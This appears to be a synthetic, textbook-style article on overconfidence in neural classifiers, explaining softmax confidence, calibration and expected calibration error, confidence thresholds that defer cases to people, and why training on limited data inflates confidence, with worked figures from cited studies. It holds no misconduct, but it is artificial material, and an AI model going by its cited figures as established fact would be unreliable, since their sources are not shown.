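# Overconfidence in neural classifiers and the use of confidence thresholds to call for human help

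## Confidence, calibration and the rule for asking a person

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or customers' messages by the department that could deal with them. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers using examples with known answers. With each answer, the network also produces its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that most users read as the chance that the answer is right.

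Many systems act on a classifier's answer when its confidence is high and hand the case to a person when it is low. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a diagnostic network that should pass control to doctors when its confidence is low. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine an autopilot that disengages in advance and alerts the driver. By their count, the general idea, called the "reject option", was already 60 years old.

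### From raw scores to a confidence

The last layer of the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

probability of a class = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

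The results are all positive and sum to one. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that picks one action from a list. When a parcel arrives damaged, the model assigns 0.64 to a refund, 0.21 to a replacement, 0.11 to escalating the case and 0.04 to asking for more information. Logits of 2.77, 1.66, 1.01 and 0 would produce those figures. Their exponentials are 15.96, 5.26, 2.75 and 1, which sum to 24.97, and 15.96 divided by 24.97 is 0.64. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, here the refund, and its confidence is that probability, 0.64.

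Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four leaves every probability unchanged. Doubling all four keeps the options in the same order but raises the refund's probability from 0.64 to 0.88. A network can therefore reach the same answer with quite different confidence, depending on how widely training has spread its logits. As Geifman and El-Yaniv remark, people often treat softmax outputs as probabilities because they are positive and sum to one, and some researchers object to that. The formula guarantees those two properties, but only a count of right and wrong answers can show whether answers at 0.64 are right 64% of the time.

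### Calibrated, overconfident, underconfident

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. If a classifier gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right, and the same should hold at every other level. In symbols, for every *p* between 0 and 1:

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer given with 0.7 confidence is either right (1) or wrong (0), so its confidence always differs from the outcome, by 0.3 or by 0.7. But Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that ten answers at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right.

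A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident when it is lower. The same classifier can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ranks overconfidence as the worse fault because it creates a false sense of security. In a system that asks people for help, overconfidence lets errors through with too little scrutiny, while underconfidence sends people cases that the machine could have handled, as Tang and Chen (2026) describe for medicine in *OmniMed-Jev*.

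Overconfidence is more familiar, and Guo and colleagues found it in the modern networks of 2017, but models can also be underconfident. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) tested a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about business cases such as invoices and security alerts. Its mean confidence was 55.3%, while its accuracy was 76.7%, measured against labels from another AI model. With this kind of miscalibration, a confidence threshold wastes people's time on unnecessary requests for help rather than concealing errors.

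Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram. Test answers with known labels are sorted into groups by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and each group is plotted as one point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. A group with mean confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8 lies 0.1 below the diagonal, which means the classifier is overconfident by 0.1 on those answers. Points above the diagonal mean underconfidence, and every group in Nandakishore's diagrams lay above it.

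The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so Lane adds error bars. A point based on six answers can fall much further from the line by chance than a point based on six thousand.

### Expected calibration error, by hand

Researchers usually summarize the diagram with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by each group's share of the answers. Suppose 1,000 test answers fall into three groups.

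| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 500 | 60% | 61% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 400 | 82% | 80% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 and above | 100 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 2.3 percentage points. This is a good score, since the best-calibrated of the ten top models on the public leaderboard that Allahyar and colleagues report had an ECE of 2.0 percentage points.

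With a threshold of 0.95, the system acts alone only on the answers in the bottom row. Their mean confidence implies 2 errors in 100 answers, but there are 12. The arrangement depends on this group, which has by far the largest gap between confidence and accuracy but only a tenth of the weight in ECE. ECE also drops the sign of each gap, so the table's total doesn't show that the first group is slightly underconfident and the other two are overconfident.

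Real models show the same mismatch. The leaderboard data include, for each model, the share of all answers that were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.95. For the GLiDE model, with its ECE of 2.0%, that share was 0.72%. A rival called FlexDM had an ECE of 4.4%, more than twice as high, and a share of only 0.25%. (A model that seldom reaches 0.95 has few chances to be wrong there, so this measure needs company too.)

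An average calibration score can hide large errors on one type of case, as well as at one level of confidence. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that classifiers predicting clinical conditions had much larger calibration errors for patients who had the condition than for those who did not. Even within one group, a single extreme error may barely change the score, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes, though in medicine that error may be the one that matters.

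ECE depends on how many groups the confidence scale is divided into. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine answers using five groups. With ten groups, the same answers give 0.176. The effect doesn't vanish with more data. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), one confidence signal had an ECE of 0.034 with ten groups and 0.050 with fifteen, measured on 842 questions.

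Wide groups make ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. For an image classifier in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the calibration error estimated with fifteen groups was about 0.02, but the true error was at least twice that. Small samples make ECE too high, because accuracy in a small group varies by chance. In simulations reported in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a perfectly calibrated confidence can have an ECE of 0.20 by chance on 25 answers, and about 0.05 on 681. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its number of groups and sample size.

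A useless classifier can also have a perfect ECE of zero. In Pavlovic's example, seven in ten pictures show cats, and a program gets this score by answering "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7, without using any information from the pictures.

For safety-critical work, Lane suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group. In the table above it is 10 points, and it identifies the right row. With a small test set, however, the result depends heavily on where the group boundaries fall. A more direct check for a system with a threshold is to count the errors above the threshold.

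### The rule, and two numbers that describe it

Call the threshold *t*. The rule is:

- if confidence is at least *t*, act on the classifier's answer;
- otherwise defer, meaning hand the case to a person.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use two quantities to describe a system that hands some cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without a person. Selective risk is the error rate on those cases.

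coverage = cases with confidence of at least *t* ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers among those cases ÷ those cases

Raising *t* never increases coverage and usually lowers selective risk, though the definitions don't guarantee the lower risk. With no threshold, the GLiDE model handled every case and was wrong 18.5% of the time. At a threshold of 0.8, coverage fell to 68% and selective risk to 5%. At 0.9, coverage was 56% and selective risk was 2.6%.

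If confidence is calibrated, the expected selective risk, or error rate on the cases the system keeps, equals one minus the mean confidence on those cases. An operator could then estimate this rate from the classifier's outputs without checking any answers.

In an invented example, a classifier handles 10,000 cases with 90% accuracy, so 1,000 of its answers are wrong. The operator sets the confidence threshold at 0.95 by weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a person's time. The system keeps 7,000 cases, a coverage of 70%, with a mean confidence of 98%. From that confidence, the operator would expect a selective risk of 2%, or 140 errors. But the classifier is overconfident, and its accuracy on those cases is only 94%, so it makes 420 errors.

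The four-point gap contributes 2.8 points to ECE, which would be the whole score if the other 3,000 cases were perfectly calibrated. But the system makes three times as many unsupervised mistakes as its confidence implies, because a few points near the top of the scale are large relative to the error rate. Lane lists a related weakness of ECE, which is that the score barely changes when a model gives a probability of 0.001 that should have been 0.01, a tenfold mistake.

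The threshold still helps somewhat in the example. The cases it keeps have an error rate of 6%, against 10% for all cases, and the 3,000 it defers contain 580 of the 1,000 errors. But an operator who has budgeted for 140 errors among the kept cases has no sign that there are 280 more.

### The safety argument

The argument for such a system is that the machine acts alone only where its mistakes are rare enough to accept, and a person handles the rest. This argument depends on five premises, any of which can fail even if the other four hold.

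1. **The number is accurate.** Among the cases above the threshold, confidence matches accuracy, so that a mean confidence of 98% goes with two errors in a hundred. In the example it goes with six.

2. **Errors fall below the threshold.** The classifier has to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones, and an accurate number does not ensure this. A classifier that gave all 10,000 cases a confidence of 0.90 and got 9,000 right would be perfectly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.95 would defer every case and a threshold of 0.85 would defer none. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, draws the same distinction: calibration gives the number a meaning but no extra power to tell right answers from wrong ones.

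3. **The threshold suits the costs, and someone has tested it on enough cases.** A 6% error rate may be fine for sorting mail and intolerable for reading scans. And a low error rate in a test is weak evidence if only a few dozen test cases cleared the threshold.

4. **Future inputs resemble the tested ones.** Accuracy, calibration and selective risk are all measurements on a particular collection of cases. The guarantees that Geifman and El-Yaniv derive assume that new cases come from the same source as the test cases, and Guo and colleagues make the same assumption for their corrections to confidence. A new scanner or a new type of customer can break it.

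5. **The person answers in time and does better.** The driver has to be awake. The person also has to beat the classifier on the deferred cases, which tend to be the difficult ones. In the example the classifier would have got 2,420 of the 3,000 right by itself, about 81%, so a reviewer who manages only 75% on them adds errors to the total.

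## Why networks trained on limited data are overconfident

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, to lower a score called the loss. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss. For a single case, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.9, and zero only when it is 1.

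A network classifies an example correctly as soon as the right class has the highest probability, but the loss can keep falling long after that. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the overconfidence of neural networks to this difference.

### How the logits grow

If a network chooses between two classes whose logits differ by 2, softmax gives the leading class a confidence of 88.1%. Tripling the weights in the last layer triples every logit, so the difference grows to 6 and the confidence rises to 99.75%.

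| | Logit gap of 2 | Logit gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.1% | 99.75% |
| Loss if the answer is right | 0.127 | 0.0025 |
| Loss if the answer is wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |

This change leaves every answer the same. If the network already answers all its training cases correctly, the change also cuts its training loss to about a fiftieth, so training moves the weights in this direction.

Widening the gap between the class scores can increase the loss on new cases. Suppose the network gets 90% of them right, with the same gap on each. As the gap grows, the mean loss on these cases rises from 0.33 to 0.60, because the loss added by the few wrong answers far exceeds the reduction from the right ones. The best gap for these cases would be 2.2, which gives a confidence of 90%. But training uses only the training cases, and the network makes no errors on them that would stop the gap from growing.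 One error per thousand training cases would be enough to stop it. With equal gaps, the training loss would then be lowest at a gap of 6.9, or 99.9% confidence.

Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, consider what happens if the logits keep growing. Confidence then approaches 100% on both training and test cases, whatever the size of the training set, but accuracy on test cases still depends on that size. In the limit, the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the error rate, so a network trained on less data is more overconfident because it is wrong more often.

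Mukhoti and colleagues observed the process in a 50-layer image network trained for 350 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After pass 150, when training switched to smaller steps, the mean loss on test photographs began to rise. The rise came entirely from photographs the network got wrong, while the loss on the others continued to fall. ECE rose over the same period.

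The same experiment included networks trained with focal loss, which pushes the network less on cases it already answers well. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 88%, focal loss at one common setting pushes about 4% as hard as cross-entropy. The focal-loss networks at first had larger last-layer weights than the cross-entropy network. Their weights became the smaller ones between passes 150 and 250, just as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated, and they ended up better calibrated. This is good evidence that weight growth contributes to overconfidence, because the experiment changed the loss while keeping the network design and the data the same.

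Mukhoti and colleagues tried stopping training early by keeping the version of the cross-entropy network with the lowest ECE on held-out cases. This improved ECE on test cases, but the error rate was significantly higher.

### Why the weights have no limit

The mathematics is clearest for logistic regression, which amounts to a network with a single layer. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a logit, and turns the logit into a probability for one of two classes:

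probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−logit))

Training data are separable if some set of weights puts every case on the correct side of the boundary. Multiplying those weights by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every case, so no finite weights minimize the loss. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that finite best-fitting weights exist if and only if the data are not separable, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) recounts.

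Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyzed gradient descent, the usual training method, which lowers the loss in many small steps. They found that on separable data the length of the weight vector grows without limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. In the long run, a million steps give weights about twice as long as a thousand steps do. Growth is slow because each case's contribution to a step is proportional to one minus the probability of its correct class. This quantity is 0.12 at a logit gap of 2 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, and it never reaches zero.

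Meanwhile, the direction of the weights approaches the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as mostly lengthening the weights while slowly rotating them. A linear classifier's answers depend only on the direction of its weights, and the length affects only its confidence. Soudry and colleagues point out that the answers can therefore keep improving after the training loss is tiny, even while the loss on held-out cases is rising. This gives engineers who care about accuracy a reason to keep training while the classifier's confidence becomes less reliable.

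The proof covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, one layer of a deep network. It assumes that training continues indefinitely with no penalty on large weights, whereas real training stops after a finite number of steps. For deep networks, the result is better at explaining why training tends to increase the weights than at predicting how large they will get.

A small data set is easy to separate, even when its labels are random. Suppose that points on a plane, no three of them on one line, are each labelled A or B by a coin toss. With three points, a straight line can separate the A's from the B's under all 8 possible labellings. With four points it can do so under 14 of 16, with ten points under 92 of 1,024, and with twenty points under fewer than one in 2,000.

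Extra features make separation easier because each adds a direction in which the boundary can tilt. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found that the change is abrupt in large problems with normally distributed features. Once the number of features per case passes a threshold, finite best-fitting weights no longer exist, with probability one. Deep networks can fit tens of thousands of training photographs without error, so "limited data" has to mean limited relative to the network, and can include a set of 50,000 photographs.

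Wrong labels in the training data can instead make a network underconfident. Zhao and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, after giving each training label a 30% chance of corruption. The network was underconfident on clean test photographs. They kept the version with the best held-out accuracy, which came at pass 61 (compared with pass 172 for clean labels), before the network had fitted all the corrupted labels. They explain the underconfidence with a simple model. If 30% of training labels are wrong and the classifier cannot memorize which ones, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 70%, even if every answer is right on clean cases. But a large network that trained long enough to memorize the corrupted labels would again approach 100% confidence.

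### The networks of 2005 and 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on problems with two classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. They compared LeNet, an older five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet, then among the most accurate types of network. On CIFAR-100, LeNet got 44.9% of test photographs wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%. The ResNet got 27.8% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5%.

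To look for causes, they varied the ingredients of newer networks one at a time.

- **Depth and width.** Adding layers to a ResNet, or adding filters to each layer, raised its ECE substantially even where it reduced errors. The smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated too.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training. It slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but made its calibration worse, whatever the other training settings.
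- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on long weights, which engineers had been reducing. The top image networks of 2015 used a tenth as much as those of earlier years, or less. In the 110-layer ResNet, less weight decay meant worse calibration, and calibration went on improving with more of it well past the setting that was best for accuracy.

Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. Three of their four results fit the account of growing logits well. Depth and width make it easier to fit every training case, and weight decay directly keeps the weights small. The batch normalization result is harder to explain this way, and they said the effect of batch normalization on the final predictions was difficult to pinpoint.

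"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" describes a training run in which accuracy improved while the predicted probabilities got worse. A variant of the 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 for 500 passes, with the step size cut tenfold at pass 250. Test error and test loss both dropped immediately after the cut. For the rest of training, the network overfitted the loss, as test loss rose while training loss fell, but test error still went down from 29% to 27%. Choosing the version with the fewest errors would therefore mean choosing one with worse probabilities.

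In a widely cited example from the same experiments, a 32-layer Wide ResNet had a mean confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 72%, according to *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021). Someone who trusted the confidence would expect 13 errors in 100 answers and get 28. The network's ECE was 15.0%, the same as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Because ECE ignores whether each group of answers is overconfident or underconfident, the two figures can match only if hardly any group is underconfident.

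Guo and colleagues measured an ECE between 4% and 10% on most of their data sets. The two clear exceptions were photographs of house numbers and a set of news articles, where the ECE was below 1%, but the networks were wrong only 2% and 3% of the time on these. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a network that is rarely wrong cannot be very overconfident on average. Relative to their error rates, these networks were about as badly calibrated as several of the others.

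### Overconfidence when data outnumber weights

All this suggests that overconfidence comes from networks big enough to memorize their training data. Bai and colleagues proved that this cannot be the whole explanation. They studied plain logistic regression with *n* training cases and *d* features, in a setting that ought to favour it. The data really do follow the logistic formula, with some true set of weights, and there are many more cases than weights. The classifier is still overconfident, at every confidence level between 50% and 100%, by an amount that is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*:

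confidence − accuracy ≈ *C* × *d*/*n*

Here *C* is a positive number that depends on the confidence level and on the strength of the true relationship. By this formula, overconfidence is twice as large with 20 cases per feature as with 40. More data reduces the overconfidence but never turns it into underconfidence.

Networks trained on limited data are overconfident because of two errors in their estimated weights. The weight vector is too long because training fits some chance patterns in the data along with the real ones, so the classes appear further apart than they are. The vector also points in a slightly wrong direction, so a case with an extreme score under the estimated weights usually has a less extreme score under the true weights.

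The effect of the two errors can be calculated. For answers given at confidence *p*, accuracy is the average of

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a* × logit of *p* + *b* × *Z*)))

where *Z* is a random number from the standard bell curve. The multiplier *a* is the true length divided by the estimated length, times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The multiplier *b* is the true length times the sine of that angle.

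Suppose the true weights have length 1, and the estimated weights are 25% too long and point 30 degrees off. Then *a* is 0.69 and *b* is 0.5. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a logit of 2.20, and multiplying this by *a* gives 1.52. Averaging over *Z* then gives an accuracy of 81%. If only the length were wrong, the accuracy would be 85%.

The theorem assumes that the features are independent and follow a bell curve, that training doesn't penalize large weights, and that *n* and *d* are both very large, with a small fixed ratio between them. Textbook statistics instead holds the number of features fixed as the data grow, and in that analysis a classifier is about equally likely to end up overconfident or underconfident. Bai and colleagues argue that a fixed ratio describes modern practice more realistically, because people tend to use more features when they have more data.

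Their experiments suggest that the result holds beyond these conditions. In simulations with only 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 cases, logistic regression was overconfident at every sample size, and the measured curves almost matched the theory. The classifier was also overconfident on 25,000 photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features each, both with the true labels and with artificial labels that followed the model exactly.

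Penalizing large weights would usually reduce overconfidence. But the penalty that gives the best calibration may not give the best accuracy, as in the weight-decay experiment of Guo and colleagues.

Bai and colleagues also found a case of underconfidence. They replaced the logistic curve, in both the data and the classifier, with one that is flat in the middle and then bends upward before levelling off. The classifier became underconfident, but only at confidences between 50% and 51%. Their proof links overconfidence to the part of the curve that levels off. Every such curve must level off somewhere because a probability cannot exceed 1, so a classifier in this setting cannot be underconfident at all confidence levels. The counterexample shows that overconfidence is not mathematically inevitable, but the exception does not extend to a threshold such as 95%.

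In logistic regression each feature has one weight, so *d* counts both, and the theorem cannot be used to determine which of them causes overconfidence. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*. They analysed a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so they could add weights without changing the features or the training cases. With almost no penalty on large weights, overconfidence was worst near the point where the training data become separable. Answers given at 75% confidence there were right half the time, no better than chance. Adding weights beyond that point improved calibration. Choosing the penalty that gave the best accuracy did not remove the peak in overconfidence, but choosing the one that gave the lowest test loss produced better-calibrated confidence.

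The theorem of Zhao and colleagues isolates the size of the training set. They constructed a problem and compared two linear classifiers for it, one trained on *n* cases and the other on 30*n*. Both may use weights up to the same generous length. With a probability of at least 90%, the following holds:

- both classifiers give every possible input a confidence as close to 100% as one likes, provided the length limit is high enough;
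- the classifier with 30*n* cases makes no errors;
- the classifier with *n* cases is wrong at least once in every 20*n* new cases.

With 100 training cases, for instance, the smaller set leaves an error rate of at least 1 in 2,000. A length limit of 58 is enough to push every confidence above 99.99%, which implies at most 1 error in 10,000. The classifier is then wrong at least five times as often as its confidence implies, yet it is no less confident than the classifier that makes no errors.

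The theorem establishes only that such a problem exists, and its guaranteed error rate is small. The construction is realistic in one respect, which is that it relies on features so rare that the smaller training set probably misses them, yet the classifier is fully confident when they appear. In practice the effect can be much larger. A CIFAR-100 network trained on 50 photographs per class was clearly more overconfident than one trained on 500.

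### Are larger models always worse?

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become more accurate but less well calibrated as they grew. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks that Guo and colleagues had studied. The best were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the sliding filters, or convolutions, of earlier image networks.

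Within most families, larger networks had somewhat higher ECE. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the smaller network had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, while the larger had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%. Longer training had a similar effect. It cut one ResNet-based network's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%, as expected if logits grow with training. One exception was a family trained on billions of hashtagged photographs, in which larger networks had both lower error rates and lower ECE.

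At the same accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than the ResNet-based family, and changing the networks' size could not close the gap. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture, the way a network's parts connect, is a major determinant of calibration. They did not establish which part of the architecture matters, and they describe their suggestion that convolutions worsen calibration as speculation.

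The only family in the study with strong underconfidence was also the only one trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class somewhat below 100%. With a target of 90% in a two-class problem, the loss on a training case is lowest at a logit gap of 2.2, and a larger gap raises it. Label smoothing therefore keeps training from widening the gap indefinitely, but it can make the network underconfident.

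Small differences in ECE can depend on the number of confidence groups used to calculate it. In the ResNet-based family, after a correction for general overconfidence, the more accurate networks had higher ECE with one number of groups and lower ECE with another. Small groups add error to the ECE estimate, and this error is smaller for more accurate networks, so the number of groups can change which network sizes have lower ECE. The larger differences between families also appeared under other measures.

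The slight loss of calibration may also matter less than the gain in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks from this family in a system that defers low-confidence cases. One had an error rate 8 points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network performed better overall as long as the system deferred no more than 70% of its cases.

In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100, all small enough to be candidates for cheap devices. They used two designs, a plain convolutional network called ScaleCNN and the more elaborate MobileNetV2. Within each design they varied only the width, and they trained each size five times.

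| Design | Weights | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCNN | 22,000 | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| ScaleCNN | 307,000 | 66.5% | 7.3% |
| ScaleCNN | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 11.0% |
| ScaleCNN | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 8.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.9% | 1.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.5 million | 65.9% | 4.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.0% | 5.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.2% | 7.2% |

As ScaleCNN grew, its ECE rose and then fell. The peak resembles the one Clarté and colleagues calculated, but nobody has shown that the two have the same cause. MobileNetV2's ECE rose across the whole range of sizes. Architecture mattered here too. At a little over a million weights, ScaleCNN's ECE was more than twice MobileNetV2's.

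Alnemari and colleagues attribute the low ECE of the smallest ScaleCNN mainly to its mean confidence (42.5%) being close to its accuracy (41.7%). Such a match does not guarantee accurate confidence on particular kinds of answer. The network with 1.2 million weights had a mean confidence of 83%, 11 points above its accuracy.

These results come from one data set and two designs, so the size at which ECE peaks is unlikely to carry over to other problems. In MobileNetV2, the last increase in size, from 9 million to 19.8 million weights, improved accuracy by 0.14 percentage points and raised ECE by 1.3. The design had reached the limit of what it could learn from 50,000 photographs, and the extra weights made it more confident but barely more accurate.

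## Whether more training data removes the overconfidence

"More data" can mean more labelled cases of the kind a classifier already handles, such as more chest X-rays from the same hospital. It can mean more pretraining data, the general data a network learns from before engineers adapt it to a task using a smaller labelled set (fine-tuning). It can also mean new kinds of cases, such as X-rays from a type of scanner missing from the training set.

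A classifier can be unsure because its weights are poorly estimated. Valdenegro-Toro notes that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but should stay high for inputs unlike anything in the set. A classifier can also be unsure because the labels are noisy, which more data does not change. If radiologists disagree about one scan in ten, collecting more scans will not make them agree. The classifier can still be calibrated if it gives such scans lower confidence.

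More data usually makes a network more confident. Valdenegro-Toro shows this for networks trained on pictures of clothes and on CIFAR-10. Overconfidence therefore falls only if accuracy rises more than confidence does.

### What theory predicts

Doubling the data without adding features should halve the overconfidence of logistic regression, for example from 8 points to 4, according to a formula by Bai and colleagues. The formula assumes that the labels follow the logistic curve that the classifier uses.

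Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, dropped that assumption. In their problem the labels follow the probit curve, which gives the area under a bell curve up to a given point. It looks much like the logistic curve but gets close to 0 and 1 sooner. For answers at confidence *p*, they derived

overconfidence = *p* − Φ(*a* × logit of *p* ÷ √(sin²θ + τ²))

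where Φ is the probit curve, θ is the angle between the estimated and the true weights, and τ is the amount of noise in the labels. The multiplier *a* is the same as in the earlier formula for logistic regression, with a true length of 1.

More data brings θ towards zero and *a* towards a fixed value. But no value of *a* makes the two curves agree at every confidence, so part of the gap remains even with unlimited data. In the example with τ = 2, the overconfidence at 75% confidence levelled off at about 0.11 percentage points. At 95% confidence, the formula gives an accuracy of 96.4% with unlimited data, so the classifier is slightly underconfident there.

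These gaps are small because the two curves are so alike. Clarté and colleagues expect some mismatch in most real data, so they do not expect the gap to vanish in general. Their analysis does not show how large the remaining gap would be for a deep network.

With very few cases, adding more may not reduce the overconfidence. In the same example, the training data are separable below about 2.4 cases per feature. Without a penalty on large weights, the overconfidence at 75% confidence stays at 25 points until there are enough cases to make the data inseparable. A penalty prevents the overconfidence from staying that high. With few cases, the penalty that gave the lowest held-out loss made the classifier slightly underconfident.

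A classifier trained on scarce data can still be calibrated. Clarté and colleagues also analysed the best possible classifier for the problem, which averages over all the weights that could have produced the data, in proportion to their plausibility. This classifier is calibrated at every size of training set, and with very few cases its confidence stays near 50%. With ten cases per feature and less noise, logistic regression was almost as accurate, with an error rate of 17.4% against 17.3%, but it was overconfident because it relied on a single set of weights. The averaging requires knowing how noise enters the labels, which people with real data seldom know.

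### Experiments with larger training sets

Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, trained a 101-layer ResNet on subsets of ImageNet, the smallest of which had two or three photographs per class. They used the same number of training steps for every subset. The network soon memorized the subsets that were small enough. Its loss on held-out photographs then rose steeply, while its error rate stayed almost flat. Dividing all the logits by a single number removed the rise. This division doesn't change which class the network predicts, so most of the extra loss must have come from overconfidence.

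Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, directly measured the ECE of classifiers trained on 200 to 10,000 simulated columns to predict whether a column of stiffer and softer material would buckle under a load. As the training set grew, ECE and error rate both fell for Gaussian processes, support vector machines and ensembles of ten neural networks. The trend was less consistent for single networks. Across training-set sizes, the correlation between ECE and error rate on the three data sets was 0.98, 0.73 and 0.98 for ensembles, but 0.85, 0.61 and 0.66 for single networks.

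Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that adding cases to the training set may help more than adding them to a calibration set. But their problem was easy to solve with more data, because sixteen numbers describe each column and the labels, which came from a physics simulation, contained little or no noise. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Beyond Accuracy*, that calibration on satellite images was worst when training used only 1% of the data.

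A much larger experiment detected no improvement. Jarugula, Nord and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation*, trained a classifier on simulated images of galaxies whose light bends around other galaxies. They used its outputs to estimate the density of matter in the universe and a property of dark energy, but the ranges around their estimates were too narrow. To test whether too little data was the cause, they compared training sets of about 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 2 million images. They detected no drop in overconfidence, although they could not rule out an effect from a tenfold increase or more.

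Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because the network has only about 100,000 weights and even the smallest set held about five images per weight. Jarugula and colleagues combined the outputs for 100 images and then checked how often the true value fell inside the stated range, which is a different measure from ECE. A little overconfidence on each image can add up to a large amount in the combined estimate.

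### The Laya experiment

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied Laya, the model that Nandakishore found underconfident on business cases. They fine-tuned it for tasks such as routing support messages, using between 143 and 2,818 labelled rows, and tested each version on 1,065 other items.

| Training rows | Runs | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
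| 143 | 1 | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| 281 | 1 | 74.6% | 9.6% |
| 564 | 2 | 79.8% | 4.1% |
| 987 | 1 | 82.7% | 5.2% |
| 1,413 | 2 | 84.8% | 6.2% |
| 2,108 | 1 | 87.0% | 6.1% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 86.9% | 7.0% |

Accuracy rose by 12.6 points as the training set grew from 143 to 2,818 rows, but ECE had no steady trend. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 points with 143 rows and by 6.6 points with 2,818. This gap grew more as a share of the error rate. With 143 rows, mean confidence implied an error rate of 20.9%, and the actual rate was 25.7%. With 2,818 rows, the implied rate was 6.5% and the actual rate was 13.1%, about twice as high.

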